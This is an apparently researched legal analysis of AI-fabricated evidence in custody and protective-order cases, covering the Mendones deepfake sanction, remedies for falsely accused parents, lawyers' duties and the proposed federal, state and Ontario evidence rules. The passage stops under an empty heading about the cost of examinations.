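Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) describes the suit as a landlord-tenant case. In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and attached videos in which a woman named Geri Haas seemed to testify for them. Landymore's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked* wrongly blames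 lawyers, since the plaintiffs represented themselves.

eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) lists nine exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected were fabricated. In two videos that supposedly showed Haas, the face hardly moved, the footage looped and the mouth did not match the words. The judge accepted another video of Haas as real and concluded that the two suspect videos showed someone else. A photograph that supposedly came from a Ring doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black and white background. The plaintiffs said two group chats came from Instagram and Zoom, but the menu bars looked like they belonged to the same app.

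Berman, who quotes the order at length for the legal technology group EDRM, describes how the judge tested her suspicion. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses were dead or unreachable. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and to explain why she should not end the case and refer them to the district attorney. In reply to the first question, Maridol Mendones swore that AI had been used in all the videos in the group that included the two suspect ones. She said that Haas had supplied the video testimony.

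The judge did not believe her. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the camera, and Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone. The argument about the phone is the weakest part of the order, because Haas or anyone else could have made the video on a computer with another company's software. The judge also suspected that someone had added to the metadata later, partly because it included a copyright claim. The comparison with the real Haas is much stronger evidence of a fake, though it doesn't show who made it.

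She then considered the penalties in turn:

- Money was too light, because a deepfake does more damage than a fictitious citation. It burdens an overworked court and erodes public confidence in it.
- Excluding the fakes would be "effectively toothless", because others might get past the court and the defendants.
- Referral for prosecution was "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial", so she made none.

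That left a terminating sanction, an order that ends the case as a punishment. The plaintiffs contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not appear at the hearing on 9 September, and she dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes her hope that the order would send an "appropriately chilling message" to other litigants. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved AI made the video, and she refused on 6 November. Their argument is hard to reconcile with what Maridol Mendones had sworn.

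The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. In a note for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra acknowledges that the risk of dismissal may deter many forgers, but calls the fake in this case "one of the worst deepfakes ever".

### Why ending the case fits family court badly

The Mendoneses lost their own claim when the court dismissed their case. But if a judge dismissed A's petition because of the forged voicemail, and B really had bruised A's arm in March, A would lose protection from a real danger. The child, who had no part in the forgery, might lose it too.

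A custody case has no equivalent of dismissal, because the child has to live somewhere. Refusing to hear a parent who faked evidence, or ruling against that parent by default, would give custody to the other parent without anyone checking whether the other parent's home is safe.

*Marine Depot Intl Inc. v. James River Grp. Inc* (2020) sets out the federal penalties for disobeying an order to exchange evidence, which range from barring a party's evidence to default judgment and contempt. Even in ordinary civil cases, a court should not impose the heaviest penalties, such as ending the case, if a lighter one would secure obedience. Kolakowski objects that lighter penalties may let more fakes through, and that risk exists in family court too. But a family judge can address it by requiring independent support for anything else the forger offers.

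### What a family judge can do instead

The judge can strike the voicemail and everything that depends on it, and must decide separately whether to disbelieve A on other matters. When a witness is caught in a deliberate lie, American courts generally allow the fact-finder to distrust the rest of the testimony but do not require it. People who have been abused sometimes invent evidence because they fear nobody will believe them.

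California judges can also settle particular facts against a party who abuses discovery. The statute, as the Santa Barbara County Superior Court quotes it, allows an order that "designated facts shall be taken as established". If A had produced the clone in response to a formal request for the original, a judge could treat as settled that B made no threat that night. It would be wrong to use the same power to settle that B is a safe parent, because A's dishonesty doesn't show whether the child would be safe with B.

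Making a forger pay the other side's fees is often the fairest penalty, since that side may have paid an examiner and a lawyer to expose the fake. Under section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise someone who signs a court paper making unsupported factual claims. The penalty usually goes to the court, but on a party's motion it can include that party's legal fees (Sonoma County Superior Court, 2025). The moving party must first serve the motion and allow the other side 21 days to withdraw the paper. The motion fails if it omits the hearing date, an easy mistake for someone without a lawyer. A forger can use the waiting period to withdraw the fake and escape the penalty.

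California's Family Code section 271 lets a judge make a party whose conduct obstructs settlement pay the other side's fees, unless the burden would be unreasonable. Section 3027.1 allows a penalty of up to the accused parent's full costs for a knowingly false accusation of child abuse in a custody case. A large award against the parent who houses the child can leave less money for the child's rent and food, so instalments may be wiser.

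A forgery can justify changing custody, but only because of what it shows about the child's interests. California judges consider which parent is more likely to let the child see the other, and cloning the other parent's voice to stop contact is fairly clear evidence against the parent who did it. Playing the fake to the child would be worse. But a parent who exaggerated a real threat out of fear may still be the safer one to live with. In *Z*, the English case of the altered drug test, the return to supported contact suited the risk because the father had been hiding his cocaine use.

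A court can hold a party in contempt for defying an order, such as one to preserve a phone, and in California also for deceiving the court. The penalty can be up to five days in jail and a $1,000 fine for each act. Because contempt is a punishment, it requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is hard to get when the only evidence that a voice was cloned is an expert's opinion. It is easier to prove that a document was altered, like the drug test in *Z*.

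### An informant's false evidence in Texas

Fabrication did lead to criminal punishment in *United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas, a case a judge described in the federal survey. The informant, whose false evidence led to an innocent person's indictment, pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The sentencing hearing took place on 21 January 2026.

Esquire Deposition Solutions includes the case in a discussion of deepfake challenges, but no public information shows that AI was used. Federal Judicial Center researchers describe the material only as "false audiovisual evidence", which could equally mean an ordinary edit or a staged recording.

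The innocent person's own case file contains no ruling that the evidence was false. Anyone who looks it up will find an indictment and an unexplained dismissal, and will have to find the informant's case to learn why. B's file may also lack such a ruling if A quietly withdraws the petition or the order expires. B may therefore prefer a hearing and a written finding that the voicemail was fake, even when a withdrawal would end the case sooner.

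### Undoing a wrong order

A person subject to a custody or protective order must obey it until a judge lifts it, because courts can punish a violation even if the order later turns out to have been based on a fabricated recording.

While the order is still temporary, the full hearing is the quickest remedy. B should attend even if the accusation seems absurd, because a judge can make a long-term order in B's absence.

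The deadlines for challenging that order are short. In California, B has 10 days from written notice of the order to ask the judge to reconsider, and must bring new facts and explain why they were not available before. B usually has to file an appeal within 60 days of notice in California and within 30 days of the decision in Washington. Appeal courts generally look only at the evidence the trial judge had, so an appeal helps B if the judge ignored a phone bill, but not if B found the bill afterwards.

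Someone with new proof of a forgery normally files a motion to set the order aside for fraud. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(3), which many states copy, requires the motion within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the order. Washington requires only that a motion based on fraud be filed within a reasonable time. Federal courts generally require clear and convincing evidence of the fraud. In a state that follows them, a petitioner could win the order by showing that the claims were just more likely true than not, while the respondent would need much stronger evidence to have it set aside.

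Some courts still apply an older distinction between extrinsic fraud, which keeps a party from presenting a case at all, and intrinsic fraud, which happens inside the hearing. Hiding the court papers from B would be extrinsic, while a forged exhibit that B had a chance to contest is traditionally intrinsic. The federal rule abolished the distinction, but in California it can still defeat a late challenge to a final judgment. The rationale is that cases should end, and a party who could have exposed a lie at the hearing is supposed to do so. That was more reasonable when ordinary litigants had some hope of recognising a forgery. Federal courts can also set aside a judgment for "fraud on the court" at any time, but they usually reserve that for conduct such as bribing a judge or a lawyer's own fabrication.

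B can instead ask the court to end or change the order. That request has no comparable deadline, but the legal test may not suit someone who was falsely accused. In Washington, the restrained person must show a substantial change of circumstances, such that the abuse will not resume, and someone who never abused anyone has no such change to show. For custody, proof that the order rested on a clone ought to count as a significant change. But a child who has lived with A for two years may have a new school and friends, and a judge could reasonably hesitate to move the child again even after deciding that A lied.

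### Police and firearms records

Courts send protective orders to state databases and the FBI's national one, so any officer can check them at a traffic stop. Federal law bars a person under a qualifying order from having a gun if the court made the order after notice and a hearing. The federal ban does not cover ex parte orders, though some states' laws do. It ends when the judge sets the order aside, but a gun dealer's background check relies on the database, so an outdated record may still block a purchase.

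Washington requires the clerk to send a termination order to the police by the next court day. Elsewhere, B should not assume that the police have received it. B should get certified copies of the new order, take one to the agency that entered the old one, and ask it to confirm that the entry is gone. Keeping a copy in the car for a while is sensible, since an officer who sees an old entry may arrest B. If B still fails a gun dealer's background check, B can challenge the refusal with the FBI or the state agency, whichever ran the check.

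A landlord or employer may still find the court's own file. Maryland, for example, lets people ask a court to shield the records of a petition that a judge denied or dismissed. B should therefore ask the court to dismiss the petition as well as end the order.

### What lawyers must do about false evidence

States adopt the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct with changes. Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know is false, and in a family case it allows them to refuse to offer evidence they reasonably believe is false. Knowledge means actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer may resolve ordinary doubts in the client's favour but cannot ignore an obvious falsehood.

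Suppose A's lawyer plays the voicemail in court and A later admits to fabricating it. Under the model rule, the lawyer must first urge A to correct the record. If A refuses, the lawyer must take other reasonable steps, which can include telling the judge, even though A's admission was confidential. California's version is weaker because it forbids disclosure that would violate the state's strict duty of confidentiality. The model duty lasts until the case ends, including any appeal, but it is unclear when a custody case ends because courts can reopen it for years.

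Rule 3.3 is stricter for ex parte requests. The lawyer must tell the judge every material fact the lawyer knows, including unhelpful ones, because nobody is there to speak for the other side. If A's lawyer knows that the call is missing from A's phone log, the lawyer must tell the judge before the judge signs the order.

Rule 3.4 forbids lawyers to falsify evidence, help a witness lie, or unlawfully destroy or hide material that may be evidence, so A's lawyer cannot suggest trading in the phone. The same rule forbids raising any matter at trial that admissible evidence will not support, and Rule 3.1 requires a basis in law and fact for contesting an issue. Under these rules, B's lawyer can make A prove who was speaking but cannot allege a deepfake just to worry the judge.

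None of these rules expressly requires a lawyer to investigate a recording that seems genuine. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a federal judge in California treated fake citations in a brief as a "simple failure to check". Checking a citation takes a minute, but checking a voicemail means at least looking at the phone and asking for the phone bill. Louisiana already requires lawyers to take reasonable care to verify that evidence is authentic, and it seems fair to expect that much work of lawyers everywhere.

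### Whether heavy penalties would silence victims

A genuine victim's evidence is often imperfect. She may have trimmed the clip, run it through a noise filter, guessed the date or lost the original when her partner broke the phone. If a judge could mistake any of this for forgery and take away her children as a penalty, she may be safest not submitting the recording. People with little money face the greatest risk because, as Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* points out, they may be unable to verify disputed evidence.

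Whether a penalty can deter forgers without deterring honest victims depends on how often judges get it wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a recording raises the chance of winning an order from 50% to 80%, and that judges expose 30% of fakes and wrongly condemn 5% of genuine recordings. A penalty as bad as losing one order would then cancel the forger's gain, because a 30% chance of the penalty offsets a 30-point better chance of an order. An honest victim would do better to withhold a genuine recording only if the penalty were more than six times as bad as losing an order. If better clones cut the share of fakes that judges expose to 6%, only a penalty five to six times as bad would deter forgers without deterring victims. If judges exposed fakes no more often than they condemned genuine recordings, no penalty could do so.

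In California, an accused person who defeats a request for a domestic violence order can recover legal fees only by showing that the request was frivolous or meant solely to abuse, intimidate or delay. The accuser's failure to prove abuse is not enough. In an elder-abuse case, San Benito County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* (2026) cites a related policy, that victims should not have to pay to vindicate their rights.

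Judges could apply the same distinction to recordings. If A cannot authenticate a voicemail, the judge should exclude it without penalizing A. Before imposing a penalty, the judge should give A written questions and a chance to answer, as Kolakowski did, and find by clear and convincing evidence that A knew the voicemail was false. Judges should also tell both parties at the first hearing that they can disclose an edit without penalty, because a victim who admits early to trimming a clip is much easier to believe than one whose opponent finds the cut months later.

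## Proposed and adopted changes to the evidence rules

Federal evidence rules do not bind state family courts, but many states copy them, so new federal wording can reach custody trials a few years after federal courts start using it. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, said in May 2026 that deepfake disputes may appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases, and that the federal rules are a model for the states. His remarks are in the minutes attached to his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

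A state could also adopt a deepfake rule for its family courts without waiting for a federal one. States have changed their evidence rules first before. When the committee proposed in May 2026 to accept the signed and sealed records of federally recognised Indian tribes without further authentication, five states, including Arizona and Oregon, had already made that change.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

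The committee's draft, as printed in May 2026, applies when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence in whole or in part. If it governed the voicemail case, B would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the message. To use the voicemail, A would then have to show the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. If B presented too little evidence, the ordinary sufficiency standard would apply, and A's sister could get the voicemail admitted by recognising the voice.

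The text of the rule clearly requires the party who objects to produce some evidence of fabrication, after which the party who offers the item carries the heavier burden. Furman's report and an April memo by Daniel Capra for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules each swap "opponent" and "proponent" once when summarising these steps.

The draft would require no more of B than Rule 901(a) requires of A today. But if both succeed, the judge would have to decide which of them was probably right before admitting the voicemail. Rule 901(a) currently lets it in however good B's evidence is, because a reasonable person could believe A.

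B would also have to give reasonable pretrial notice of any evidence of fabrication, unless the judge ordered otherwise. Capra considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days, but thought exceptions would become the norm because a party may discover signs of a fake at any time. At the May meeting, the committee agreed that the notice need not be in writing, so raising it at a pretrial conference could be enough.

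The draft extends to records that Rule 902 allows to be authenticated without a witness, so a certified message log would be open to the same challenge. It defines generative AI as a computer system that emulates the structure and characteristics of input data to create synthetic content. The committee took that definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One member said he could not tell from the definition what it was meant to cover.

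Even if A met the heavier burden, B could still argue at trial that the voicemail was fake. Furman compared this to a confession. After a judge admits one, the defendant may still tell the jury that the police coerced it.

### Where the draft came from

The draft grew out of a proposal by Grossman and Grimm. By November 2024, the committee was considering a Rule 901(c) on "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. That wording would have covered any electronic forgery, whatever software made it. The library's example of the problem is a fake phone recording of a spouse in a custody fight.

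In an early version of the proposal, B would have had to persuade the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not fabricated or altered. A could still have had it admitted by showing that its value as evidence outweighed its prejudicial effect on B. That was hard on B, and the balancing test was strange, because a recording that a judge has just found to be probably fake has little value as evidence. The May 2026 draft requires less of B and makes A address authenticity directly. Both changes seem like improvements. But the draft covers fewer cases than the early version, and most of the known forgeries in family cases would fall outside it.

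Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, proposed a bigger change. She wanted judges rather than juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, because research was starting to show that jurors cannot reliably detect deepfakes. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she said in 2024 that the committee had dismissed the idea "out of hand" and that judges would get no new tools for at least three to five years. It now looks likely to take slightly longer. Her proposal would change almost nothing in family court, where the judge already decides whether evidence is authentic.

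Delfino did persuade the committee on scope. She argued that a rule about "artificial intelligence" would cover security footage sharpened with an AI filter or a transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Limiting the rule to generative AI was meant to exclude such tools. The distinction is less clear than her examples suggest, because some noise-removal programs now rebuild a voice with a generative model. B could argue that a voicemail A had cleaned this way was fabricated "in part", even though B had spoken every word.

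### Rule 707 and the detector printout

If B runs the voicemail through a detection website and brings the printout to court, a different proposal, Rule 707, would apply. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might include emails or faxes. Critics also found the rule's exception for "simple scientific instruments" vague.

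The committee considered three redrafts in May 2026 and preferred a middle one. It would cover evidence that is a product of AI, comes without an expert witness, and would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and meet the same requirements as for an expert's opinion. Meeting them would normally take an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, although in exceptional circumstances other proof would do, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Facts that judges can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps, would be exempt.

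A detector's score fits this description because it is an opinion. An examiner who testified that the voice was synthetic would have to satisfy Rule 702, and B should not be able to avoid that requirement by submitting the same conclusion in writing. A's voicemail does not fit, because A offers it as a recording of B speaking, not as a conclusion that a machine reached. A also denies that AI was involved. If that is true, the voicemail is not a product of AI, and if it is false, A is unlikely to offer proof of which cloning service made it.

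Rule 707 would therefore not keep out deepfakes offered as real. Five commenters on the rule asked for a deepfake rule. They included Melissa Sims, the Florida woman jailed over a text message that she said was fake; the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people; and Grimm and Grossman.

Under the redraft's note, judges evaluating a detector should consider whether its training data represent the kind of case at hand, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether the other side had enough information to challenge it. If the recording were an angry voicemail, most printouts from public detection websites would fail on validation alone. The Justice Department, which opposes the rule, warned in its letter to the committee that a company might invite a challenge to its own detection tool so that it could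 advertise a win.

It is uncertain whether B could use a printout that fails Rule 707 to trigger Rule 901(c). Rule 104(a) exempts judges from most evidence rules when they decide admissibility, and the redraft's title refers to evidence "presented at trial". But lawyers usually read "evidence sufficient to support a finding" as admissible evidence. If a score alone were enough, B could try detectors until one flagged the voicemail, which would put the heavier burden on A. The committee should prevent this if it publishes the two rules together.

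### The Rule 104 amendments

Of the proposals that bear on recordings, only the amendments to Rule 104, which governs how judges decide preliminary questions, are open for public comment. The comment period runs from 14 August 2026 to 15 February 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*.

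The amendment to Rule 104(a) would add a sentence requiring the proponent to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, unless another rule provides otherwise. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in 1987, but the rule has never stated it. The amendment to Rule 104(b) would drop "conditional" relevance, which applies to evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. The proponent would only have to show that whoever decides the facts could reasonably find the evidence relevant.

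Neither change would make it harder for A to get the voicemail admitted. Rule 901(a) sets its own standard for authentication, so it falls within the exception in the new sentence. Furman's report calls the phrase "proof sufficient to support a finding" confusing and removes it from Rule 104(b), but nearly the same words remain in Rule 901(a) and appear in draft Rule 901(c). Capra's memo and one committee member also described the authentication threshold as the Rule 104(b) standard. A lawyer who cares about recordings could usefully ask, before the deadline, how the old phrase relates to the new wording.

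### The decision to wait

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish draft Rule 901(c) for comment, mainly because courts had dealt with few deepfakes and only 15 of the 931 judges in its survey had faced a challenge. It kept the draft so that a rule would be ready if the problem grew.

The Justice Department was the firmest opponent of a special rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said courts had handled edited photographs for years under the existing rules. She thought a new one might encourage parties to claim falsely that evidence was a deepfake, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Other members added that courts have long dealt with forgeries, and that offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime, which deters people.

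Shapiro also asked how an opponent could ever produce evidence of fabrication if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra admitted the difficulty but answered that some signs lie outside the sound or picture, such as which device a file came from and whether it is stored among other genuine files. By October he had a list of such signs for the rule's note, including missing metadata. That is a reasonable answer for a company's records, but in a family case the other parent usually has the device.

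Furman thought AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors who see or hear them. Capra again criticized the low standard in current law. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the rule at once. Capra had argued that publishing would not bind the committee, which could withdraw the rule after the comment period if few deepfakes appeared.

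The small number of reported cases is a weak argument when applied to family courts, whose rulings are seldom published. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, told the committee that trial judges often settle questions about AI evidence without a written opinion, so a lack of reported cases reveals little. She was discussing Rule 707 and criminal trials, but her point applies more strongly to protective order hearings.

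The Justice Department was preparing a separate survey of administrative law judges and hoped to have results in September 2026. These judges decide matters such as benefit claims without a jury, and they see many people without lawyers. Their working conditions are much closer to those in family court, so their answers should be a better guide for states than the federal survey.

### The October meeting and after

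Instead of publishing, the committee arranged to hear from outsiders at its autumn meeting, which was scheduled for Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*) on 15 October 2026 (Lexvisio, *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses*, 2026). Capra planned two panels, followed by a committee discussion. On one, AI experts would discuss how the technology was changing and what terms a rule should use. The other would consist of trial lawyers with experience of deepfake disputes.

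Not all the lawyers who prepared for the meeting were asking for a rule. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks mainly for companies that defend lawsuits, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether either draft was necessary and whether companies could work with them. A day after the meeting, IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could become a serious challenge for American courts.

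By November the project was losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. The obstacles were worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and disagreement over how to define AI. Rule 707, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel had earlier described as the committee's preferred proposal, has now stalled too. The Standing Committee, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

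If Rule 901(c) had been published in summer 2026, it could have taken effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a draft published in 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. A state that copies federal rules would then need time for its own process before its family courts could apply the rule.

### How Rule 901(c) would work in a family case

Suppose A and B's state adopted the May 2026 draft word for word, and it applied at their custody trial. The outcome would depend on what B brought:

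| B's evidence | Rule 901(a) today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "deepfake" and nothing else | A's sister recognises the voice and the voicemail comes in | Same as today |
| A sworn denial | Comes in | Unclear |
| A phone company record showing no call | Comes in, though the judge may not believe it | A must probably show that it is more likely than not authentic |
| Proof that someone spliced two real calls in an ordinary audio editor | May still come in | Same as today, because generative AI did not make it |

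The most common case is a sworn denial, and Furman and Capra disagreed about it in May. Furman thought a defendant might shift the burden fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that a simple claim would not be enough, because a judge would have to find the evidence sufficient. A judge applying a sufficiency standard does not decide whom to believe, which favours Furman's reading. But B's denial, even if true, does not show that AI made the voicemail, because it is equally consistent with a mimic or a splice. A strict judge could refuse to shift the burden for that reason.

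The disagreement matters because almost any parent who disputes a recording will be willing to swear that it is fake, honestly or not. On Furman's reading, A would face the heavier burden nearly every time, even when the voicemail is genuine. On Capra's, an innocent B whose phone company has already deleted its records might never get an inquiry.

The heavier burden also has less effect in a court without a jury. Its purpose is to keep jurors from hearing a recording that the judge thinks is probably fake. In a family case, the judge who applied it would already have heard the voicemail and would decide the whole case by the same preponderance standard. If the judge thought the voicemail 60% likely to be genuine, the judge would admit it with or without the new rule. At 40%, a judge today can let it add a little to the other evidence, such as the hospital's record of A's bruise, but under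 the draft the judge would have to ignore it. So the rule would change the result, protecting an innocent B or hurting an honest A, only when the judge doubted the recording and the rest of A's evidence fell just short.

The draft might do more good by making judges rule openly. A family judge can now admit a disputed voicemail and decide the case without ever explaining how much the voicemail affected the decision. If the draft applied and B produced enough evidence, the judge would have to decide whether the voicemail was authentic, and an appeal court would have a ruling to review.

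Under the committee's note, the testimony of a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to meet the heavier burden, because such a person "may well think" a deepfake is genuine. In many family cases that testimony is the only evidence available. The note's reason applies to A and A's sister, since neither saw who was speaking into the other phone. It does not apply to a parent who filmed an argument in the kitchen, because that parent was there and cannot have mistaken a fake for the real event. The parent's testimony is either true or a lie, and judges decide that question in every contested hearing. A state that copied the rule should say in its own note that a person who made a recording, and saw what it shows, can meet the burden by testifying.

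The proposed rule would not affect some of the most important hearings. When a judge considers an ex parte request, nobody is present to object. The rule also need not apply where the other evidence rules need not, as in a Washington protective order hearing. A respondent who receives the papers five court days before the hearing could give little pretrial notice, though a judge could excuse the short notice.

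The limit to generative AI is the part of the proposal that fits these cases worst. A parent shown to have relabelled a contact or cut messages from a screenshot, as in the California and North Carolina cases, would still face today's low standard, while weaker proof of a voice clone could trigger the higher one. James Dever, the judge who chairs the Standing Committee, asked in May why the burden should shift only for AI fakes. Capra answered that AI fakes are becoming far more common and are harder to detect, and that covering every forgery would disturb settled law, particularly on evidence from social media. Furman pointed out that a wider rule would at least remove the need to define generative AI.

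Capra's answer is persuasive for federal jury trials but less so for family court. Forgeries made without AI may also do damage there, and a parent may be able to prove that a message is false without knowing how it was made. A version of the rule for family court could drop the reference to AI and keep the requirement of specific evidence.

### What supporters of the rule reply

Supporters can fairly say that the rule would protect A. as well. New York's highest court rejected the videos in *Matter of M.S.* although nobody had presented evidence that they were fake. Judge Singas, dissenting, quoted draft Rule 901(c) and called the federal committee's approach "thoughtful". Under the draft, the mother's lawyer would have had to produce evidence of fabrication before the county had to do more than match the room and identify the people. Capra told the committee that the rule would have changed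 the results in both that case and *Burnley v. Valentin*, the Virginia dispute over a recorded phone call.

Capra expects judges to get better at deciding whether recordings are authentic because they make many such decisions, while a juror makes one. That argument works even without a jury, since a family judge may hear hundreds of recordings in a few years. But it depends on judges finding out when they were wrong, and a judge who believes a convincing voice clone may never learn of the mistake.

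Capra also replied to law professor Ed Cheng, who thinks people will learn to trust recordings less. Capra expects that to take a long time, during which fakes would keep fooling people. He also argued that general distrust would apply equally to deepfakes and genuine videos, when the court's job is to tell them apart. For a parent whose only evidence is a genuine recording, this second argument is the strongest reason to want some rule, though not necessarily this one.

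### Louisiana, California, New York and Utah

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer breaks the rule by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing the problem, if the lawyer knew of it or would have known after reasonable diligence. The code governs civil cases generally, so the duty should apply to lawyers in custody disputes.

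The Louisiana duty covers a doctored PDF as well as a voice clone. If it had applied to the father's solicitors in *Z*, they would have had trouble defending their conduct, because a client's insistence on sending his own drug test report is a good reason to call the laboratory. But the act does not raise the standard for admitting evidence or address parents who have no lawyer.

California's Senate Bill 11 would have required the Judicial Council to study how AI affects evidence and to develop any rules judges needed to assess claims of AI fabrication, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would also have required sellers of cloning software to warn their users, so the veto may not reflect a judgment about evidence. The council could still write such rules without a new law, as long as they did not contradict the Evidence Code. For example, the council could tell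 judges what to ask about A's voicemail, but only the legislature could raise the sufficiency standard in section 1400.

A court decision, *Matter of M.S.*, has already affected New York's family courts. A party who offers a video without a witness to the events should now expect to prove that it is reliable. State legislators have also considered a bill, first introduced in 2023, under which a court could admit evidence created by AI only if independent evidence substantially supported it and the proponent showed that the AI was reliable. The bill would amend the state's civil procedure law, which the Family Court uses where its own act has no rule. But its test would do little to keep out a deepfake unless someone first showed that AI had created it.

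The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed state Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft" in January 2025, seven months before the federal Rule 707 went out for comment. The Utah drafts were probably responses to the same concerns about AI as the federal rule, though a draft can remain one for years, as the federal Rule 901(c) has.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is closer to a formal rule than the federal committee is. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent a heavily revised set of rules to the attorney general, and that its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected the new text in November 2026.

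If a party admits that AI produced a piece of evidence, a judge could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide proof that the result is valid and reliable. A detector printout would presumably fall under this rule, as it would under Rule 707. Lauwers regards prompts as a difficult case because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy but can also distort the answer. The judge could not force a party to disclose them but could exclude the evidence if the party refused.

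The rule on undisclosed AI evidence, including deepfakes, is stricter. Once a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI-generated material, it would presume the item inadmissible. Draft Rule 901(c) would shift the burden as soon as a reasonable person could find the item fabricated, whereas Ontario's presumption would apply only after the judge had decided the hard question of whether AI made the item. Much therefore depends on who has to prove that, and to what standard. A parent who used AI to clean up a genuine recording should also disclose this at the start, because the rule could apply to an honest enhancement that the parent forgot to mention.

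These are rules of civil procedure, and Ontario's family courts have their own Family Law Rules. A family judge may turn to the civil rules when the family rules do not cover a matter adequately, so A or B could ask the judge to apply the new provisions, but the judge could refuse. Ontario's Evidence Act, which does apply in family cases, requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic record is what the party claims. Rules of court cannot override the Act, so a family judge in Toronto who heard A's voicemail would start from much the same low threshold as a judge in California.

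## Parties without lawyers

If neither parent has a lawyer, each has to work out alone which records matter, how to get them, and what to say when the judge plays a voicemail. Most parents in these cases are in that position.

### How many parties have no lawyer

People started 31,415 domestic relations cases in Colorado between July 2025 and June 2026. These include divorces, disputes over parental responsibility, and some administrative child support orders. Neither side had a lawyer in 68% of the cases when the courts counted in late July, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026). Among individual parties, 76% of those who filed and 74% of those who responded had no lawyer. The share of cases with no lawyer on either side ranged from 52% in one judicial district to 81% in two others. Some of these people will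 hire a lawyer before trial, but the count also treats anyone who once had a lawyer as still having one.

Colorado counts restraining orders together with debt collection and eviction cases, but Maryland counts them separately. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts reported that 20% of petitioners and 16% of respondents had a lawyer at 1,910 final protective order hearings in April 2026. Both sides had a lawyer in 9% of hearings, and neither did in about seven in ten. Lawyers are probably somewhat more common in contested hearings, because the total includes cases that ended when the petitioner did not turn up.

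In the first three months of 2026, neither party had legal support in 49% of private family cases (mostly disputes between parents) in England and Wales (New Law Journal, *Slight improvement in public family law resolution*, 2026). Both sides had lawyers in only 13% (Today's Family Lawyer, *Latest family court statistics paint 'stark picture' of access to justice*, 2026). In the remaining 38%, only one side had a lawyer. Legal aid goes mainly to people who can show evidence of domestic abuse, so in those cases the parent without a lawyer may well be the one accused.

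American estimates are rough. IAALS (2016) reported a consensus that in some courts 80% to 90% of family cases had at least one party without a lawyer. ISBA's *No Access to Justice Without Access to a Lawyer* (2025) puts the range for Cook County, Illinois, at 50% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use. KCUR (2023) explained in a report from Kansas that courts do not have to provide lawyers in protective order cases because the cases are civil.

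### What an examination costs

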